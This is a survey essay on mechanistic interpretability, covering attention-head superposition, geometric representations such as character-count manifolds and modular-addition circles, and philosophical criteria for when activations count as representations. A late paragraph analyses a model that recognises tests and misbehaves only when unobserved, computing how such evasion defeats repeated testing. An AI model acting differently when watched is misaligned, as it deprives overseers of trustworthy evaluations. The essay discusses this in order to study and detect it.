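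A better fit with several heads doesn't have to come from superposition. If two heads both carry out ordinary induction, for instance, a feature for induction would fit best using both, even though each head would be easy to understand alone. Luger and colleagues want an example in which the behaviour is hard to see in any single head and emerges only when looking at several together.

The same problem affects the evidence in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 narrower units, only 64 of which are active for any token. About 25% of the learned units were spread across several of the original heads. One unit, which continues repeated phrases with the word "you", was divided almost equally between two heads, but both were already recognisable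 induction heads.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of a behaviour shared between heads. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together favour recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

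A catalogue would probably list only one head in this layer as a previous-token head, because only that head puts most of its attention (about 60%) on the previous token. The experiment shows that the mechanism extends to other heads. There is weak evidence that these heads read different parts of the previous token's vector, which could let the layer copy more information than one head can. This is still not the example that Luger and colleagues want, because the preference for recent tokens is visible in individual heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads used for them, which they have not shown here.

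Cases in real models are hard to settle partly because nobody knows exactly which computations the models perform. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes that a head that looks uninterpretable may have several functions or may perform part of a function shared with other heads.

The number of behaviours also depends on the units a method allows. Each unit in He and colleagues' method writes along a single direction, so copying repeated text appears as separate units for "you", surnames and Italian, among others. Luger and colleagues suggest it may be better to treat such copying as one behaviour with many output directions. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural number of directions per behaviour by grouping features that used the same mixture of heads. They found groups of every size, with no clear boundary between narrow and broad behaviours.

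### From four heads to the rest

The four case studies show that certain kinds of head exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common they are. Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. They found it without much searching and expect to find more like it, which is some evidence of how common such heads are, but not a count. HeadVis also makes it easy to start with heads that have extreme values on some measure, which Luger and colleagues say are often the interpretable ones. Researchers are therefore less likely to notice a head with middling values on every measure.

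Many heads remain to be examined. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. One of the smaller models, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, has 192 heads by their count. To estimate how many heads resemble the line-width head or the answer-selection head, researchers would have to draw heads at random, describe each from one set of texts, and test the description on another set. They would also need to include heads that attend over long distances, which Luger and colleagues say the literature has studied less.

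## Geometric structure in activations and whether the model uses it

Researchers first found the line-width head while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps text to a fixed width. Their study is also the strongest evidence that a language model computes with a geometric shape in its activations. Such shapes are easy to find. If we average a model's residual vectors for each month and plot the averages along the directions in which they vary most, they often form a circle. This doesn't show that the model uses the circle to count months, because neighbouring months might lie close together only because they appear in similar texts.

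### Counting characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. Its input is tokens, so it also has to learn how many characters each token contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) tested this with prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability.

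A linear probe is a formula, fitted to examples, that estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Early in the model, such a probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than the straight line that storage along a single direction would produce. Capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number (the count) fixes a point's place on it. Ten dictionary features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, mark out points along the curve.

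The curve also has ripples. Vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions, vectors for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and vectors for counts still further apart become similar again. The researchers reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest. Since the simulated points don't count anything, we should expect ripples wherever many ordered values share a few dimensions, whether or not a model uses those values.

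### Detecting the end of a line by rotation

To use the curve, an attention head has to compare the count at the current token with the line width, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Put both numbers on a circle at 6° per character, so that a count c and a width w become

(cos 6c°, sin 6c°)  and  (cos 6w°, sin 6w°)

If W_Q rotates the count by 30°, which equals five characters, and W_K leaves the width alone, the attention score is

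score = cos(6(w − c − 5)°)

For a width of 40, the score is 0 after 20 characters, 0.87 after 30, 1 after 35 and 0.87 after 40. It peaks when five characters remain. The same rotation works for a width of 50, where the score peaks after 45 characters.

If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the score would be their product times a constant. It would change steadily as the line got longer, with no peak near the limit.

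A single rotation is ambiguous because the score is 0.87 both when no characters remain and when ten remain. A second head that rotates the count by ten characters gives 0.5 and 1 in these cases, so the two scores together distinguish them. The circle also repeats after 60 characters. Spacing the characters more closely would fix this but flatten the peak. At 1.2° per character, being five characters off lowers the score only from 1 to 0.995. Combining several circles with different spacings gives both a long range and a sharp peak, which is one way to understand why the real curve takes up more than two dimensions. Describing the curve with such circles captured at most 10% less variance than the best possible set of directions.

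Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they call boundary heads, that work much like this. They trained probes for the character count and for the line width, then passed the count probes through a head's query weights and the width probes through its key weights. In the residual stream, each count probe was most similar to the probe for the same width, with cosines of at most about 0.25. After the boundary head's weights were applied, each count probe was most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width, and the largest cosines were close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no structure.

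Cosines between queries and keys depend on the head's coordinates, so the value near 1 is weak evidence by itself. The attention weights don't depend on those coordinates, and they are consistent with the cosines. Each boundary head's response peaked at a different distance from the end of the line. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, while the outputs of two others varied most between 10 and 20 characters and between 5 and 15, respectively. The sum of their outputs separated all the distances clearly.

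### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. In the first, they removed the directions in one early layer that hold the character count, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. The model's loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break, whereas general damage would have affected other predictions too.

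The second intervention changed the count instead of removing it. In the test prompt, the current line had 42 characters, and the natural next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten more than that. The line limit was 50, so the model predicted a line break, with a probability of 0.79. The researchers then replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

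new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

At the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, swapping only the part of the activations in a six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap worked later in the model, in a two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining.

These swaps show that the model's decision depends on the contents of the subspace. They do not perfectly isolate the character count, because the averages also differ in other properties that vary with line length, such as the number of tokens.

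A third test changed only the input text. The researchers noticed that some character-counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a place from which a new count might start. They reasoned that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should upset the count, and it did disrupt the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect mostly came from code, and strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers thought to try "@@" after studying the heads and would not have thought of it from a plot of the curve.

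Gurnee and colleagues also traced the steps before and after the rotation. Heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Their outputs estimate the character count at about four per token, corrected for long and short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

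The study does not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles multi-token words. The method was also less direct than the finished account suggests. The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and swaps alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then found the right quantities using dictionary features and QK attribution.

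### An uncertainty axis in production models

Interventions have given weaker evidence that models use other shapes. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) started from small transformers trained on problems where Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each answer. Their last-layer value vectors lay close to a curve ordered by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The researchers looked for the same arrangement in production models, including Pythia-410M, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B.

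Prompts on a single subject were expected to make the arrangement simpler, as in the small models. This clearly happened in Llama, where the share of variance in the two main directions rose from 51.4% on mixed prompts to 73.6% on mathematics. In Phi-2 the share barely changed (60.6% and 63.5%), and in Pythia-410M it was above 99% in both cases. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the first direction's share is 79.6% in one place and 12–25% in another.

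To test whether the models' states move along this arrangement as evidence accumulates, Agarwal and colleagues gave the models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. Bayes' rule again gives an exact level of uncertainty for each prompt. The absolute correlation between this uncertainty and a value vector's position along the main direction was 0.65 to 0.80. The movement persisted when they replaced the sentiment words with unrelated tokens, but largely disappeared when they shuffled the labels or removed the examples. The position therefore reflects the evidence in the examples, not just the prompt's format.

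The interventions used Pythia-410M. At a given layer, the researchers took the main direction u of the value vectors, which they call the entropy axis, and removed it from each value vector v:

new v = v − (v · u)u

As a control, the researchers removed a random axis in the same way. Removing the entropy axis in a single layer reduced the correlation between that axis and the model's uncertainty from about 0.27–0.32 to nearly zero, while removing a random axis changed it by only about 0.01. The model's behaviour changed only modestly in either case, and removing the entropy axis did not consistently do more harm than removing a random one.

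Agarwal and colleagues then removed the axis from five of the 24 layers at once. The correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's average error and its agreement with the exact Bayesian answers changed by less than 1%. Removing random axes left the arrangement intact and slightly improved the model's estimates. They conclude that the axis is "a privileged readout of uncertainty rather than a singular computational bottleneck".

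The behavioural result supports the second half of this conclusion, since the model can do the task about as well without the axis. The effect on the geometry confirms that the cut worked, but does not show whether the model used the axis. The cut sets every value vector's component along u to exactly zero, so that component cannot correlate with anything at that point in the network. The same would happen with any direction that had correlated with uncertainty, including one that the model ignores.

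The null result also has several possible explanations. The axis tracked uncertainty only weakly in this experiment, so most of the relevant information may have been elsewhere. The cut changed only the value vectors and left 19 layers untouched. The measure of behaviour may be insensitive, because the production models' estimates were already off by 0.31 to 0.44 bits before the cut, compared with less than 0.1 bits in the small models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be spread over many dimensions and layers. In their discussion of limitations, they describe all the findings as correlational and call for this kind of intervention, even though they report one elsewhere in the paper.

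A more informative test would replace the uncertainty represented in the subspace for one prompt with that from another, as in the experiment on character counts. If the model then became as uncertain as the second prompt warranted, the subspace would be part of the computation. In the paper's closest experiment, moving the value vectors a fixed distance along the axis had small effects on the model's estimates, in a consistent direction, while moving them along random axes had almost none. This is only weak evidence that the model uses the axis.

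### Steering along a curve

When activations form a curved arrangement, anyone who wants to change the model's state has to choose which path the change should follow. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. They call the model's internal estimate of these its belief.

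They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and held the standard deviation at 100. The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve. Probes identified which of the nine means a list had with 0.87 accuracy in the first layer and 0.99 in the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means also worked for nearby pairs but did worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean across the whole range.

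Sarfati and colleagues then tried to shift the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The usual method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moves the activations along a straight line, which leaves the curve that the averages lie on, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. The predictions reached a mean of 500, but their spread was much larger than intended. When the researchers instead followed a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for each mean, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

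They also steered with the probes. Steering in a straight line from the probe for 300 to the probe for 700 again distorted the predictions. A curved path, based on how the probes change with the mean, preserved the spread better, but only between 300 and about 500. A direction that is good for reading a quantity is therefore not always good for changing it.

The comparison shows that the curve matters for controlling the model's predictions, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its estimate. The first experiment changed activations in the last layer, just before the model turns them into predictions. The fitted curve passes through averages that produce the right predictions, so following it should work better than leaving it, however the model reaches its estimate. Sarfati and colleagues did not look for the circuits that produce the curve.

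The model's own states also leave this curve when the evidence changes. When the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wider spread is sensible after surprising data. The curve with a fixed spread is still the right path for an experimenter who wants to change only the mean.

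### Adding numbers on a circle

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can write down complete algorithms and compare them with what the network does. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, so that sums start again from 0 after 58. Model A had fixed attention that weighted all tokens equally, and Model B had ordinary learned attention. Both models arranged the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that they used different algorithms.

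A clock with 12 hours, spaced 30° apart, shows the difference. To add 10 and 3, the algorithm that the paper calls the Clock adds their angles. The sum of 300° and 90° is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. Adding the angles of two vectors requires products of their coordinates, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Attention can supply such products, because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on other vectors.

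The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, which is again one o'clock. An MLP with ReLU units can do the doubling without multiplication, because it can easily compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The algorithm is named for its midpoints, which are spread over the whole disc like toppings on a pizza, while the Clock algorithm's points stay on the rim.

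The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm lacks. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 6 and 7, which have the same sum on this clock. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ, and the network cannot tell these pairs apart from this circle alone. If θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c the following logits:

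Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas by reducing Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the model's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Model B got every sum right with three circles.

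Two further measures can be computed without isolating circles. Distance irrelevance is low when the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the output responds in the same way to a small change in either input's vector, as it should if the network averages them. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

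The researchers also increased attention gradually by mixing the learned attention pattern with a constant one. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock by these measures, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Networks on both sides of the switch had circles, so the presence of circles could not be used to identify which algorithm a network used. Circles are not inevitable either, since only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task had circular embeddings. The researchers left the other arrangements largely unexplained.

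Even the account of the Pizza algorithm contained a purely behavioural step. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the evidence for angle doubling came from running the MLP on every possible input. That test showed what the MLP computes but not how its neurons compute it.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the contrast and argue that networks with constant and learned attention implement the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by the circle each neuron responds to and studied each group's inputs before the ReLU step. These inputs should form a circle if the network had already added the angles, as the Clock algorithm requires, and a filled disc if it had averaged the vectors.

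They downloaded one Pizza model and one Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found nearly identical discs in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In hundreds of newly trained networks, they also recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. In both designs, these were mostly pairs of equal or nearly equal numbers. On a statistical measure of distance, the two designs were about 0.03 apart, while both were at least 0.17 from a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

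This is strong evidence that learned attention does not usually produce a pure Clock, but weaker evidence that the two designs compute in exactly the same way. In the paper, the distance between them was 0.77 on gradient symmetricity, the measure that should reveal multiplication, compared with 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons in the networks with learned attention that respond to the sum itself, and they describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. A component with less than 1% of the variance would hardly show in a plot of the disc but could still affect the output. The networks that Zhong and colleagues called Clocks may therefore be closer to Pizzas with some multiplication added.

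Part of the disagreement is about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, "despite their low level differences". Each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers. In one group, for example, the spacing is 59/15 ≈ 3.93, so the group responds almost identically to numbers about four apart. Other groups have other spacings, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. Both formulas above fit this description, since they contain the factor cos(θ(a + b − c)). At this level there is one algorithm, and whether a network multiplies or averages is part of a more detailed description.

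### From a shape to an algorithm

Large language models can represent values on a circle without computing answers by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for other sums, and then converting 14 to February. The features involved have periods of 2, 5 or 10, which suit decimal addition, rather than 12.

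In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested whether circuits for different cyclic tasks can use each other's activations. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to move one or two steps forwards or backwards among weekdays, months, musical notes and similar sequences. Seven kinds of sequence had a circular arrangement and a small set of MLP neurons that largely sufficed for the task. The sets for different tasks shared few neurons. They then switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, and filled those neurons with activations from the first task.

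Activations from a weekday prompt that asked for two steps forward helped the model move two steps forward among months far more than activations from a weekday prompt that asked for a different step. The average difference was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the lost performance. Both kinds of activation came from a task with a circular arrangement, so the benefit depended on the operation and not on the circle alone. A finer comparison of how the circuits move points around the circle was almost useless for predicting which transfers would work best, with a rank correlation of 0.03. Almost all the evidence comes from one model, and only three of the seven circuits met the original standard on new prompts.

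In these cases, four claims need separate evidence, even though a single plot can seem to support all of them. A shape shows which inputs have similar activations at one layer and on one set of texts. If a probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information that a later layer could read, though perhaps none does. The probe for character counts succeeded with a single direction, although the boundary heads need several.

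Showing that a model causally uses information requires an intervention that changes the output in the way expected from that information, and changes it more than a comparable random intervention does. Swapping one character count for another passes this test. Removing the entropy axis does not, although the model may still normally use that axis. Even a successful swap does not identify the algorithm, because two algorithms can use the same variable differently.

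To specify an algorithm, researchers have to name the operations that connect one representation to the next and find a prediction that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. For example, if a model finds the month six months after August by decimal addition, it should form an intermediate state that represents 14, whereas moving around the circle of months would take it from August to February without that state.

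## When an internal pattern counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any vector inside a model a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that carries information about something and thereby helps explain what the system does. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of a representation in this narrower sense when they swapped one character count for another inside Claude and changed whether it broke the line. But why should we care what produces a system's behaviour if we can already describe that behaviour? And what does it take to show that an activation represents one property rather than another?

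### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known answer to the first question. He argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view refines the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is the machine.

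Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores it. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

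Block imagines a machine that looks up its replies in a list covering every question anyone could ask in the time allowed. Asking more questions would not reveal that it was only looking up answers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Block claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, and he admits that he cannot say much about what the right kinds have in common. His argument does not require intelligent beings to work alike. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved just like us but processed information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing.

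Block's argument gives some reason to favour attention patterns over outputs, because the patterns are inside the model. Two models can give the same answers with different patterns, as the models trained on brackets did, and the patterns are then evidence that they work differently. But if we ask how a single head works, its pattern is the behaviour, and the same argument applies again. We could replace the head's QK circuit with a table that stores the right row of weights for every position in every possible text. The table would be huge, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. The model's patterns and outputs would stay the same, but the head would no longer compare queries with keys.

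No real head is such a table, because a head has to compute its scores from residual vectors with one fixed set of weights. This rules out Block's extreme case but leaves open which properties of the tokens the scores depend on. Some internal differences don't matter, such as those introduced by rewriting a head in other coordinates, and Block himself says that a difference in processing alone proves nothing. His argument gives us a reason to examine how a head produces its attention pattern, but it doesn't give us a test for whether what we find is a representation.

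### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes such a test. A set of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

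Harding draws these criteria from conditions that philosophers widely accept, and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. They apply to parts of a model, so a part can meet them whether or not the model as a whole has beliefs.

Suppose a head in a bidirectional model like BERT attends from "she" to "Maria" in "Anna lent Maria a coat because she was cold", but to "Anna" if we replace "cold" with "kind". The model's task is to name the person who was cold or kind. We want to know whether the head's output at "she" represents which woman the pronoun refers to.

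To test for information, Harding uses a probe, which here tries to predict the referent from the head's output. The probe's average loss on new sentences sets a lower limit on the information in the outputs:

information ≥ uncertainty before seeing the output − average loss of the probe

Suppose each woman is the referent in half the sentences, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, and is right nine times out of ten, has an average loss of

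−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the outputs carry at least 0.53 bits about the referent.

The attention weights also carry this information, since we can guess the referent from them, but the rest of the model receives only the head's output. If the head turned both names into almost the same vector, we could still guess the referent from the weights, but the head's output would give later layers almost no information about it.

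Showing that the model uses the pattern requires an intervention that removes the information about the referent and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. The answer should then get worse in the expected way, so a model that gave "Maria" a probability of 99% should now give each name about 50%. If it started to answer "coat", the intervention would have damaged something else.

To test for misrepresentation, we need sentences that the model gets wrong. Suppose it answers "Anna" when the right answer is "Maria", and the head attended to "Anna". We change the head's output so that it indicates Maria, again leaving everything else unchanged. If the model now answers "Maria", the head had misrepresented the referent. If the head's original output already indicated Maria, the mistake must have arisen elsewhere. An output with no information about the referent would fail to represent it rather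 than misrepresent it.

The table shows how far each kind of evidence can go for this head.

| Evidence | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to the right name in new sentences | Yes for the weights, not for the output | No | Can only point to possible cases |
| A probe reads the referent from the output | Yes | No | Can only point to possible cases |
| Feature pairs explain the attention score | Suggests which property to test | No | No |
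| Removing the whole head harms the answers | No | Shows only that the model needs something from the head | No |
| Removing only the referent harms the answers as expected | No | Yes | No |
| Correcting the referent repairs wrong answers | No | Supports it | Yes |

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes between forming a feature that a probe can read and using that feature. Formation and use need separate tests because a model may not need a feature that researchers can read, as with the entropy axis in Pythia-410M.

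### Saying which property it is

The hardest part of these tests is changing one property without changing others. In our example, the cold woman is always the one who receives the coat, so the head might track who received something and use the word "cold" only to choose between giver and receiver. Changing its output from Anna to Maria would change both properties. We would need other sentences, such as "Anna borrowed a coat from Maria because she was cold", where the cold woman is again the receiver but now comes first, and "Anna asked Maria for a coat because she was cold", where nobody has received anything yet.

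Nobody can control for every property, so Harding suggests training probes for as many plausible ones as possible and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they removed the character count. Sometimes no intervention can separate two correlated properties, and Harding allows that there may then be no fact about which one the activations represent. Evidence for a representation comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what we want to explain.

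We also don't know how later layers read the head's output, so an intervention could stop our probe from detecting the referent while later layers could still use it. Harding therefore requires the intervention to work against every probe that is a plausible stand-in for the rest of the model. Plausible probes might be linear, or no larger than they need to be. These limits are open to revision, but without any limits a probe could do the computation itself, as the flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues did.

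*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) usefully distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which carries it, from its content, which is what it is about, and points out that researchers use "feature" for both. For our head, the vehicle might be a direction in its output, and the content is that "she" refers to Maria. Two researchers could agree on the direction and still disagree about whether it represents the referent of "she" or the person who receives a coat.

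Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for their purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. If our head passes the tests on questions about coats, we still don't know whether it represents referents when the model summarises a novel. This is a real limitation, although repeating the tests on other tasks can reduce it. The misrepresentation test still seems worth keeping in practice, because it is the only one of the three that involves the model's mistakes.

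### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods are too fragile to identify beliefs, desires or intentions in a language model. They criticise a common procedure of finding an internal state, comparing it with a list of features a belief should have, and concluding that it is a belief if it matches. Herrmann and Levinstein, for example, list accuracy, coherence with other beliefs, uniformity across subjects, and use in guiding behaviour.

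In a typical study, researchers train a probe to separate true sentences from false ones using the model's activations. Friedman and Duede point out that the probe may be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. One early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later researchers found directions that generalise better, but researchers still disagree about whether models have beliefs.

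The main worry is that a probe cannot tell belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. Both states can guide behaviour across many subjects and must be fairly coherent. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief should respond to evidence and otherwise stay the same across contexts. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does.

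Intentions raise a similar problem. The philosopher Iwan Williams studied the internal states a model uses to plan the last word of a rhyming couplet. He doubted that these states involve the commitment typical of human intentions, because a rhyme the model does not choose still influences the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B open while carrying out plan A. Examining an internal state in isolation may not show whether it involves that kind of commitment.

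They take their model from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Another of its examples is weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After observing how the fish catch prey, they tried signals confined to a small area and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

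Friedman and Duede propose to study models in the same way, as participants in conversations. Researchers would vary the training and system instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the conversation so far. Friedman and Duede cite experiments by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about a question, their stated views often shifted, and so did their choices. Friedman and Duede also call for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false.

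### What behaviour can and cannot separate

A mechanistic researcher will reply that behaviour alone can't show which internal cause produced it. A model that changes its stated view after a debate may have been persuaded by the arguments, or it may only be going along with the other speaker, and these causes call for different remedies. Friedman and Duede correctly say that the results of Geng and colleagues can be stated without mentioning beliefs. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model after a long conversation, but a developer needs to know the cause to decide what to fix.

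Better experiments can narrow this gap. For example, one could present the same arguments in a new conversation where the model has no user to please. If the model's view still shifted, the arguments would be the more likely cause. Block's machine shows that a series of such experiments may never establish how a system works, but real models are not built like that machine, so this is a weak objection to any particular experiment.

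A more serious difficulty, which Friedman and Duede mention themselves, is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in the other 5%. It will pass any one test with probability 0.95, so a single test is far from severe. If its failures to recognise tests are independent, it will pass 20 tests in a row with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and 100 with probability of about 0.006. A large enough set of tests would then be severe. But if the model recognises every test of a certain kind, adding more tests of that kind does not make the set more severe. In that case, it would help to find an internal state that tracks whether the model takes its situation to be a test.

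Friedman and Duede's arguments mostly count against studying internal states on a narrow range of inputs, and much less against studying them at all. A researcher could record activity along a supposed truth direction while varying the stakes and the evidence. If the activity changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, it would look like belief rather than acceptance, and an intervention could test whether the model's answers depend on that direction. Friedman and Duede do not reject such work, but they say it cannot be the whole account, or even the largest part of it.

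Past studies of single heads support the weaker version of their claim. When Luger and colleagues tested the line-width head on every year, the behavioural results corrected the mechanistic account but did not replace it.

### Choosing a level of description

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) objects instead that researchers look at parts that are too small. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Large models are also complex systems with countless weak interactions, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin with higher-level properties.

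Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long. If so short an explanation were possible, we might not have needed such a large model. Any summary will also omit rare cases, where many of the risks arise. Turner and colleagues' work gives the compression argument some support, since a complete account of even the tiny language model they studied was unreadable. But most researchers try to explain one behaviour at a time, which doesn't require a short account of the whole model. The objection about rare cases also applies to the higher-level descriptions that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, since these leave out even more detail.

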